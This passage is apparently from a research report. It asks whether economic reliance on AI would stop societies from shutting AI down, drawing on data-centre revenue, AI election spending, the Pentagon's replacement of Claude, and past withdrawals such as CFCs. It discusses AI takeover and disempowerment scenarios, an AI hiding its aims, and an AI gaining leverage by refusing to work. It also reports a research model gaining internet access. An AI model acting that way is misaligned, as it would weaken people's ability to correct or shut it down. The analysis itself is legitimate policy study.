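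The low share of posts about work may also be weak evidence about economic dependence, because a business that relied on GPT-4o would be more likely to contact OpenAI directly than to post under a hashtag. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations whose work relies on an older model can keep using some older models for a limited period, though GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT. Customers who can get this extra time have little reason to protest in public, so a study of social media posts would mostly miss them.

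## Do investors, towns and governments already defend AI for economic reasons?

Few of the people who protested over GPT-4o mentioned money. Investors, governments, AI companies and towns with data centres would all lose large sums if AI stopped, and some would lose money even if it grew more slowly. If premise 4 is right, some of them should already be defending AI.

Investors, towns and governments often defend the AI industry rather than AI systems themselves. A company that lobbies for a permit to build a data center wants to make money, and its engineers could still switch off every model running there. Human control is more directly at stake when a company fights a law that would require it to report dangerous faults or would allow a regulator to stop a model.

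### Investors and savers

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters backed limits on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Two days later the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The Nasdaq 100, mostly technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). A saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost about $4,400 that day, even if she had never chosen to invest in AI.

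Investors feared that construction of AI data centres would slow down. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who expected companies to cancel at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US. The day before, Meta's president had said that building data centres in the US was "going to be harder".

Shares rose on Wednesday, when investors already knew the election results, so the election can't be the whole explanation for the reversal that followed (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for data centres, but The Straits Times also mentions worries about how companies would fund them.

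The sell-off shows that savers' wealth depends partly on AI, but selling shares does not defend AI. Selling is easier than campaigning, and it removes an investor's reason to campaign. Falling prices can still influence a government. In April 2025, markets fell sharply after President Trump announced new tariffs, and he suspended most of them a week later.

Savers as a group can't avoid the loss by selling, because somebody has to own the shares. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, made up about a third of the S&P 500's value at the end of 2025. If they lost half their value and nothing else changed, the saver with $100,000 would lose about $17,000. At the regulators' figure of $10 million per life, avoiding a one-in-600 risk of dying is worth about that much, so she would have a financial reason to oppose a shutdown only if she thought the danger was smaller.

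More people are also acquiring a direct stake in AI. On 19 November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The company's structure gives these shareholders almost no control, so they could not outvote founders who decided to withdraw a dangerous model, but they could still press a government not to order a withdrawal.

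### The fear of recession

Some officials have used the economy's reliance on AI as an argument against slowing down. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards." Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) says he was citing a report that this investment made up nearly half of US GDP. The figure was actually half of GDP *growth*, which would be 1% of GDP if the economy grew by 2%.

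Sacks denied that he wanted the government to rescue AI companies. But in May 2026, two months after leaving his post, he wrote that stopping progress in AI would be like halting the US economy, and that AI had produced 75% of growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, also quotes his answer to AI's critics: "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is."

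The 75% comes from adding up investment in computers and related equipment, software, and research and development, which together contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2%. But the total includes software and research unrelated to AI. Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points, so the same method would credit consumers with 54% of growth. The two shares add up to 130% because other items, on balance, reduced growth. These accounts subtract rising imports from growth, and the US imports many of its AI chips, so buying fewer of them would reduce GDP by less than it reduced investment.

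The milder claim that AI investment was sustaining growth has better support. Fortune (2025) reported that Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, found that all other private fixed investment was declining, and that Deutsche Bank considered AI investment critical to growth.

However, investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $1 trillion on data centres this year and $1 trillion next year, the second trillion would add nothing to next year's growth. A government that avoided a pause in construction to protect growth would therefore still lose this support once construction levelled off.

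A fall in share prices could also hurt the economy, though perhaps less than Sacks feared. The economist Josh Bivens estimates that people spend about two cents less for every dollar they lose in the stock market. A $10 trillion fall would therefore reduce spending by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks that probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. His estimate covers only the effect of lost wealth, so the damage would be greater if construction collapsed at the same time.

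These figures measure what companies spend on building AI and are weak evidence of who needs it. If a country stopped building data centres, its hospitals and banks could keep using the AI they already have, and could still depend on it long after construction had stopped contributing to growth. The recession argument is therefore a reason to protect construction. It is a reason to keep a particular model running only if switching that model off would scare investors away from the rest of the industry.

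Officials also argue that the US must not fall behind its rivals. Trump's executive order of December 2025 weakened state rules on AI, on the grounds that global dominance required companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026). This argument resembles Christiano's story, in which any country that shuts AI down alone becomes weaker than the others.

It is hard to tell how much either argument motivates the government. Sacks favoured light regulation throughout his time in office, and he is a venture capitalist. An official who already opposed regulation would have found the recession argument useful whether or not he believed it.

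### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives have paid for election campaigns both for and against stricter rules, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

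Leading the Future, the largest network, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the group behind it.

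By late June, groups that favoured stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by those that favoured lighter rules, according to Fortune (2026). Olson's theory of small groups with large stakes explains why a few companies would pay for such campaigns, but not why Anthropic, one of the companies with most to gain from AI, paid for the side that wanted stricter rules. Anthropic may believe the danger is real, or expect rules to burden its rivals more.

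| Contest | Largest AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Alex Bores; over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District, House | $857,000 for Scott Singer; $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |

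The New York contest is the most relevant to human control. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing him, while Public First backed him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan noted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future therefore didn't prevent a supporter of AI safety from winning, but Bores's defeat may have discouraged other politicians from writing similar laws.

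In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the industry's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because crypto groups spent about $170 million of the combined $250 million. Democrats also did well across the country, so some of the Republicans AI groups backed would probably have lost anyway.

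The industry can lose elections and still have influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that crypto groups give money to likely winners partly to reward their loyalty. CNBC (2026) reported in July that donors to AI groups were hoping to shape the AI bills that Congress was drafting. The votes on those bills will be a better test of the donations' influence than the election results.

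### Loudoun County's tax revenue

Loudoun County, Virginia, has more than 250 data centres and expects about $1.3 billion in tax from them this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). That is about $2,900 for each of its roughly 450,000 residents, nearly three times the first yearly payment from the national AI fund that Bernie Sanders proposed. Data centres make up 71% of the county's business property (Loudoun Coalition, 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Overview*).

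Much of this money comes from taxes on computers rather than buildings. The Blue Ridge Leader reports that the county taxes equipment at $4.15 per $100 of value and buildings at $0.805. A company pays $41.5 million a year on a billion dollars' worth of servers, but about $8 million on a building worth the same. Servers lose value quickly, so revenue would start to fall if companies stopped replacing them. In a lasting AI shutdown, revenue would fall much faster, because companies could sell the servers or move them elsewhere.

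Loudoun was a centre for ordinary internet services long before the AI boom, and those services would continue if AI were shut down. If AI accounted for half the revenue, a shutdown would cost the county $650 million a year, or about $1,400 per resident, and the county would have to cut services or raise taxes to make up for it.

County officials know this revenue could disappear. They set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund to deal with the risk, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The fund would give the county more time to adjust, but only if officials keep the money in reserve instead of committing it to permanent services.

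The county doesn't always defend the industry, though. It has begun to restrict new building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. The local Democratic Party wants the state to end a tax exemption for data centre equipment, according to its *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. Like the Alaskans who would rather cut oil companies' tax credits than their own dividend, its members want the industry to pay more.

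Restricting new data centres doesn't threaten the revenue from existing ones, and may even protect it by persuading residents to put up with them. Loudoun's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a shutdown. The closest thing to an open defence comes from Louisa County, also in Virginia, where a speaker named Williams told Cville Right Now that revenue from the current data centres could exceed the county's entire operating budget. He added that neighbouring counties would take the projects if Louisa refused them. If every county reasons this way, each may accept data centres that all of them would prefer to keep out.

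Virginia has since spread this dependence more widely. A new state tax will raise most of its money from data centres in Loudoun and neighbouring Prince William County, and some of that money will help pay for public transport and schools elsewhere, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. The tax makes data centres less profitable, but it also gives people who live far from them a reason to want them to stay.

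### Towns that turned data centres away

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten US states in November 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects.

A large investment does not always win local support. Meta plans a $1 billion data centre in Piqua, Ohio, equal to $50,000 for each of the city's 20,000 residents, but voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

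In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor, Greg Abbott, after promising a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott had also told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to impose restrictions hold about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity. Such restrictions affect AI companies directly, since one site under construction in Texas is meant mostly to serve Anthropic.

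Residents objected mainly to the local effects of data centres. Mahoney (2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*) reports anger over electricity bills and pollution. Some also resented the subsidies. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*) that rural Texans saw officials close schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. Bove adds that a data centre needs few workers once construction ends, so most residents would never earn a wage from it.

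These votes show that politicians can resist a very wealthy industry, and they make it less likely that towns will support AI without question. But the voters were refusing new buildings. They could still use ChatGPT, which runs elsewhere, and they didn't give up any revenue that was already paying for their schools.

Piqua had no data centre revenue to lose, whereas Loudoun receives more than a billion dollars a year. Pierson's work on welfare cuts suggests that this difference matters, because people defend benefits they already receive more strongly than those they might receive later. Towns that held votes are also not typical, since ballot measures are more likely where opponents have already organised. A fairer test would be a vote in Loudoun on closing data centres that already pay for its services.

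### What the public and AI insiders want

National polls also show more worry about AI than loyalty to it. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published by AP-NORC in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If people who depend on AI are persuading themselves that it is safe, as Davidson's scenario suggests, most of the country does not yet share that belief.

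The polls don't show whether people who rely on AI are less worried about it than everyone else. Gallup found that 53% of employees use AI at work. If 64% of employees think AI is developing too fast, at least 17% of employees must both use it at work and think this, since 53 and 64 add up to 117. So anywhere from 32% to 100% of the employees who use AI at work could think it is developing too fast.

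Many of the people who profit most directly from AI have called for slower development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Some companies have paused part of their own work.

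This is hard to explain if people's financial stakes determine their politics. Many of these employees probably own shares in their companies, and they know the technology better than most investors. Some may value their own survival above their shares.

A slowdown that applied to every company might cost the leading ones less than it seems, though, because each company spends billions to avoid falling behind. They could all save money by slowing down together, and those in front would keep their lead. Sacks called a plan that Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. But like the 1,000 firms in the earlier example, a company could sincerely fear the danger and still want rules that bind its rivals too.

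Amodei also opposes a general pause, and the employees asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate halt. So their support for a gradual slowdown is weak evidence of how they would respond if ordered to switch off their company's main product.

Researchers could give AI shares to people chosen at random and later ask them about regulation. This would test whether profiting from AI changes people's views, rather than their views leading them to invest.

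In an experiment reported in *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave randomly chosen voters small amounts of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade before Israel's 2015 election. Those voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. They held too little for their votes to earn them much, and Jha and Shayo concluded that trading had made them more aware of what conflict costs the economy. Owning AI shares could similarly make people pay more attention to what an AI shutdown would cost, even if they had little to lose themselves.

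## Could a society still withdraw from AI it relies on?

People can physically switch off today's AI, as even MIRI accepts. It runs mostly in large data centres, which need electricity and cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival state could disable a dangerous AI project fairly easily, by means ranging from secret cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. This suggests people might be able to stop using AI if relying on it started to go badly wrong.

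### Why people might turn back in time

Tom Davidson gives reasons for optimism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. A coup or a sudden takeover by AI may become obvious only when it is too late, and whoever was behind it would resist any response. Gradual disempowerment would unfold much more slowly. Once it had begun, people would understand it far better than they do now and could respond more effectively. If it became so bad that everybody was losing, everybody would have a very strong incentive to stop it. Davidson concludes that work on the problem can probably wait.

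Like Carl Shulman, Davidson expects that fairly well-aligned AI could help people build better-aligned AI. He imagines millions of AI systems working on this for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans.

He thinks world leaders could reach an agreement too, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a rival that broke the agreement. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power.

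Davidson wrote these rough notes after a couple of days with Kulveit and colleagues' paper, but the advantages they describe are real. For example, AI could help retrain a hospital's staff or rewrite a company's software so that people could maintain it.

The longer a society waits to withdraw from AI, the less able it becomes to work without it. After 20 years a hospital would understand a fault better than it did after two, but many of the staff who remembered the old methods would have retired. Waiting makes sense only if the knowledge gained outweighs the added difficulty of a shutdown, and nobody has measured either.

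A strong incentive may not be enough, either. The 1,000 firms in the earlier example all wanted a ban, but none would give up AI alone. People who had reached absolute disempowerment would have the strongest reason to act but very little leverage.

Davidson's hope that AI could help a society withdraw from it assumes that the AI is not severely misaligned. People who distrusted their AI would also have to distrust its advice about how to replace it. They could still check some of its help. For example, an examiner can tell whether a retrained nurse is competent, even if an AI taught her.

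### Edison's tribute and three blackouts

MIRI replies that the obstacles to a shutdown are its cost and the difficulty of getting agreement. It calls "we can just shut it down" a *fabricated option*, one that sounds available only because the speaker has left out the difficult parts. It adds that advanced AI has nothing like an off switch. It isn't clear what would happen if the US president ordered every AI lab to shut down tomorrow.

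MIRI's main historical example is the proposal to cut off America's electricity in memory of Thomas Edison, which it says failed after a swift outcry. Hoover (1931), in *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, instead explains that he made inquiries and learned that cutting the current would be "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supply, sanitation, lifts and hospitals all needed electricity.

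Hoover's statement doesn't mention protests or a cost in dollars. He may have rejected the idea only because he thought it would kill people. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that opponents would block a shutdown than MIRI suggests. It is still good evidence that the country had come to depend on electricity, only 49 years after Edison opened his first power station in New York.

MIRI also says we are arguably already as dependent on AI as Americans were on electricity in 1931. Hoover's list makes this hard to believe, because if generative AI stopped tonight, water would still come out of the taps and the lifts would still work.

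MIRI uses two blackouts to show the harm a deliberate shutdown might do, but some of its figures are wrong. It says the Texas grid went down for over two weeks in 2021 and some 700 people died. According to FERC (2021), the US energy regulator, the longest outages lasted about four days. Svitek (2022) reported in The Texas Tribune that the state's final count was 246 deaths, including some from causes such as road accidents in the storm. MIRI's death toll is close to an estimate by BuzzFeed, which put the true number at four or five times the 151 deaths Texas had acknowledged by then.

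The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US and Canada left some parts of the US without power for four days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). MIRI gives a shorter duration, 29 hours, and as many as 90 deaths. That death figure is Anderson and Bell's (2012) estimate for New York City alone, so the total was probably higher.

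| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million | Up to 4 days in parts of the US | About 90 in New York City |
| Texas, 2021 | Over 4.5 million | Up to 4 days | 246 (official); about 600–755 (BuzzFeed) |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 55 million | About 10 hours | About 167 in Spain; no clear rise in Portugal |

The figures for 2025 come from *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026), which compared deaths in Spain over three days with the number expected without a blackout. The true excess could plausibly be between 28 and 300. Most of the extra deaths were among women aged 85 or over, and there was no clear excess over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been frail enough to have died within days anyway.

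Many deaths in a blackout are indirect. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, suggests that people in New York may have died because lifts and underground trains stopped, ambulances took longer and pharmacies closed. A planned AI shutdown would leave the electricity on and could give hospitals time to prepare. We therefore can't use the blackouts to estimate how many people a shutdown would kill, but they support MIRI's political point that it is hard to campaign for something with a known death toll.

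Texas also provides a counterexample, because much of its blackout was deliberate. The grid operator ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. FERC calls this the largest controlled power cut in US history. The operator could act without first persuading both political parties because it already had the authority and its instruments showed that the grid was failing.

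The California utility PG&E did something similar with more notice. In October 2019 it cut power to more than two million people because it feared that its lines would start wildfires in high winds. The year before, one of its lines had started a fire that killed 85 people.

So institutions do sometimes impose harmful shutdowns to prevent something worse. But in both cases the danger was familiar, and people expected the power to come back soon. A warning about a misaligned AI would probably rest on evidence that few people could judge, and perhaps nobody would know how long the shutdown had to last.

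### Stopping a model may not stop the harm

According to Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, switching off an AI also works only if people notice the danger in time, the danger comes from components they can reach, and stopping those components does not create a greater hazard.

Suppose a bank finds a serious fault in the AI that approves its loans. The bank can switch the AI off in a minute, but the loans already made will remain. Other lenders may also have used the AI's credit scores in their own automated decisions, which will continue after the shutdown. Undoing these effects could take the bank years.

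The Sienickis add that an organisation with no workable alternative to an AI can find it increasingly hard to intervene, even if it keeps legal authority over the AI and physical access to it. Their test is whether people can still reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of their formal right to withdraw.

They list six things that affect whether people can intervene. People need to be able to see what the system is doing, trace the source of the problem and isolate the faulty parts, and they need the authority to act. The other two are how much important work relies on the system and whether there is an independent fallback. The paper doesn't include a way to measure any of the six or weigh them against one another.

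A backup should be independent of the AI it would replace. A hospital might run a second copy of its AI in another city in case the first data centre fails. That protects patients from a power cut, but if the fault is in the model, both copies have it and the hospital has to stop two systems.

The test also has to specify what the hospital would change to, because whether its reliance is reversible depends on the alternative. The hospital might be able to change to another company's AI within months but need years before it could manage without any AI.

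### From pausing to giving up AI

There are at least four ways to withdraw from AI, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

| Withdrawal | Who must agree | What users lose | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of new models | The developer | Nothing they already have | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
| Replace one model with another | The customer | Time, money and any difference in quality | US Department of Defense, 2026 |
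| Remove AI from one sector | A regulator or legislature | AI's benefits in that sector | City bans on police facial recognition |
| Remove AI everywhere | Rival governments | All of AI's benefits | None |

AI companies have already paused or delayed training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

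These pauses barely affected the people who rely on AI, because ChatGPT and Claude kept running. They may not have slowed AI progress much either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses can end the race between states. Even a long pause wouldn't stop dependence from growing, since firms could keep adopting existing models.

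Replacing a model is harder because customers have to change how they work. The US Department of Defense replaced Anthropic's Claude in 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on restricting its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

By then the department relied on Claude for intelligence analysis through a system called Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved off Claude and that Maven had switched months earlier,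 according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By early October, a little over seven months after the designation, the department had stopped using Claude.

The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, but the removal was delayed. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says nobody has explained the delay.

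Anthropic fought the designation in court. In August a judge ruled that the department could stop using Claude but could not punish the company by telling contractors to cut ties with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Neither ruling required the department to keep using Claude.

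The change doesn't seem to have hurt the department much. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he was defending his own department's decision. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as AI agents and access to email, so the difference reflects the government's software more than its choice of model.

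The department no longer depends on one supplier, but it is no less dependent on AI. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the department now uses several. One official won't look at work unless staff have put it through AI at least once.

The case also shows that easy replacement doesn't always make AI safer, since customers can drop a cautious model as easily as a dangerous one. The department left Anthropic because it wanted fewer restrictions.

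Replacing a model across a whole economy could take much longer. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned that American companies were building on Chinese models with downloadable *weights*, the numbers that make a model work. Removing those models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen wanted to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they had a reason to emphasise how hard removal would be.

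Their estimate is still plausible. The Pentagon is one customer with a chain of command, whereas thousands of companies may use Chinese models, sometimes in software they bought from someone else. A company that has downloaded a model can also run it without the developer's help, so the developer can't withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

Removing AI from a whole sector means going back to human work or older technology. The closest cases are bans on police use of facial recognition. In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to pass one. New Orleans followed in 2020, but in 2022, as violent crime rose, it allowed the police to use the technology again to investigate serious crimes.

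These bans were easy to introduce because police had never stopped using other methods to identify suspects. Even so, one lasted less than two years. A ban on AI in medicine would face much stronger pressure if doctors had come to rely on it, because the patients who lost out would be identifiable people with families.

No country has tried to remove AI everywhere. A government that did so alone would weaken itself against its rivals, as in Christiano's story. If countries signed a treaty to remove it together, each would gain by secretly keeping some AI. People could also run downloaded models on their own computers, or look for other ways around a ban, as Italian ChatGPT users apparently did.

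### How societies gave up other things they relied on

Societies have withdrawn from harmful products before, though usually over many years. The costs below measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Withdrawal | Time taken | Cost | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting CFCs | 8 years after the 1987 treaty in rich countries; until 2010 elsewhere | About $4 billion in aid to poorer countries, plus industry's costs | Other chemicals |
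| Leaded petrol for cars | 1973–1996 in the US; until 2021 worldwide | About $600 million a year for the steepest US cut | Unleaded petrol |
| Russian gas in the EU | From 45% of gas imports in 2021 to 19% in 2024 | Over €600 billion in government help with energy costs | Gas from elsewhere and lower use |
| Huawei equipment in Britain's 5G networks | 2020 to a deadline of 2027 | Up to £2 billion, by the government's estimate | Ericsson and Nokia equipment |
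| Pandemic closures, 2020 | Weeks | World output fell by about 3% that year | Work and study at home, for some |
| Fossil fuels | Still about four-fifths of the world's energy, over 30 years after the first climate treaty | About $2 trillion a year of investment in clean energy | Renewable and nuclear power |

A good substitute made most of these withdrawals possible. Drivers could make the same journeys with unleaded petrol. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024, but it could still meet demand because it had built wind farms and could burn gas.

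Where the substitute wasn't ready, governments often made exceptions. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs, let companies keep making them for asthma inhalers, and American patients could still buy the most common CFC inhalers until the end of 2008. Many small aeroplanes also still use leaded fuel.

Exceptions of this kind spare the people whom a ban would hurt most, and a few inhalers do little damage to the ozone layer. Similar exceptions would suit an AI that did a small amount of harm with each use. They would be much more dangerous with an AI that sought power, because a single copy left running in a hospital might be enough to cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

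A substitute can also have its own faults. Companies replaced CFCs in many uses with related chemicals called HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had to negotiate another agreement in 2016 to cut HFCs.

It also helps if people can see the harm. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and a few countries restricted their use in spray cans. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. In 2020 governments closed schools and businesses within weeks, as hospitals filled and people saw deaths rise every day.

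Societies have sometimes stopped using a product for other reasons. Public health experts warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but American drivers didn't switch to unleaded in large numbers until the 1970s, when carmakers fitted new pollution controls that lead would have ruined. Europe gave up Russian gas partly because Russia cut off much of the supply. In both cases, the reliance could have lasted much longer if ending it had depended only on a warning.

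A ban is easier to negotiate and enforce when a product has few suppliers. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, agreed in 1988 to stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels, by contrast, have thousands of producers, and some governments depend on the revenue.

Compensation can persuade people to give something up when they would otherwise lose too much. Rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs, and European governments helped households with their energy bills. When the US told small telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment, it initially set aside $1.9 billion, though the companies expected the work to cost about $5 billion. Many couldn't finish, and in December 2024 Congress provided another $3 billion.

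### Which of these conditions AI would meet

The small number of suppliers is what would most help a society withdraw from AI. Three products dominate the market for large language models, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government that wanted to stop the leading models would therefore have few companies to deal with. That would help less with models people had already downloaded, and the suppliers might by then be far richer than DuPont ever was.

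Harm from AI may be harder to detect than damage to the ozone layer. A fault that made an AI give dangerous medical advice would eventually show up in hospital records, but one that slowly shifted power away from people might look like ordinary economic change. Harm would be even harder to detect if the AI hid its aims. There might never be a measurement, like those of the ozone hole, that most experts accept before the damage is severe.

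Governments could compensate people for lost income, but the money would help only if there were still enough goods and services to buy. The payments of 2020 worked because farms, power stations and food shops kept running. European governments could pay for gas from Norway or the US because those countries had gas to sell. If AI did most of the world's work and everyone switched it off, governments could still hand out money, but there would be much less to buy with it, and the hospital's patients would still need doctors.

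Whether a society could withdraw from an AI system depends most on what would replace it, which is usually another AI. A single bad model is therefore fairly easy to replace. But switching would achieve little if all the leading models shared the same fault, much as replacing CFCs with HFCs swapped one environmental problem for another. The only independent substitute would then be people and older machines.

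Easy replacement can even weaken that fallback. Each time an organisation solves its problem by switching models, as the Pentagon did, its people keep losing practice at working without AI, which makes it harder to give up AI altogether later.

Davidson's optimism is therefore well founded when a fault affects one supplier, or when people notice it early in a field where they can still do the work. It has much less support when a fault affects all advanced AI after people have lost their skills. His argument that AI could help would matter most in that case, because AI might repair the fault without anyone having to withdraw, but this would work only if people could trust the repair.

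A society might also have too little time to withdraw. Christiano thought the AI takeover in his story might follow the slow phase within about a year. Rich countries needed eight years to give up CFCs, even with good substitutes and a treaty that nearly every country signed. Only the pandemic closures and the first cuts in Europe's use of Russian gas happened within a year. People accepted the closures partly because they expected them to end, and many governments began to lift them within months, before there was a vaccine.

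## Would reliance on AI take control away from people?

People depend on farmers for food without being ruled by them. A city would be in trouble within hours of losing electricity, yet the company that runs the grid can't choose the mayor. So even a society that couldn't give up AI without unacceptable losses might still control it.

Suppliers gain power over the people who depend on them only if they can credibly threaten to stop supplying them. A farmer who refused to sell would go broke while his customers bought from someone else. A power company often has no rival, but it needs the income, and the government can fine it or take over its lines.

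### Who could better afford a break

Suppose a hospital and an AI company together produce benefits worth $100 million a year. If they stopped working together, the hospital's own staff would produce $40 million, and the company could earn $10 million by selling its computing power to someone else. Working together therefore gains them $50 million (100 − 40 − 10). If they split that gain equally, the hospital gets $65 million (40 + 25) and the company gets $35 million (10 + 25).

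If the staff fall out of practice and could produce only 10 without the AI, the gain from working together rises to 80, and an equal split of that gain leaves each side with 50 in total. The hospital gets 15 a year less than before, although the AI works just as well and nobody has threatened to switch it off.

| Hospital's best alternative | Value of the alternative | Hospital gets | AI company gets |
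|---|---|---|---|
| Its own skilled staff | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| Staff who are out of practice | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| A rival AI company | 80 | 85 | 15 |

A good offer from a rival supplier protects the hospital even if its staff have lost their skills, because the hospital can switch. Farmers have little power over the people they feed for the same reason.

The hospital is bargaining with the company that owns the AI. An AI that does whatever its owner tells it has nothing to bargain for. An AI would gain power from the hospital's dependence only if it could refuse to work, or if people thought it might.

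Even a supplier that carries out its threat may not get what it wants. Russia cut off much of Europe's gas, and Europeans paid heavily for it, but they bought gas elsewhere and went on supporting Ukraine. But AI, unlike gas, could do a government's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to use AI to write and interpret laws and to run their police and armies. A state that relied on AI for all this would need the AI's help even to resist the AI.

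### What AI still needs from people

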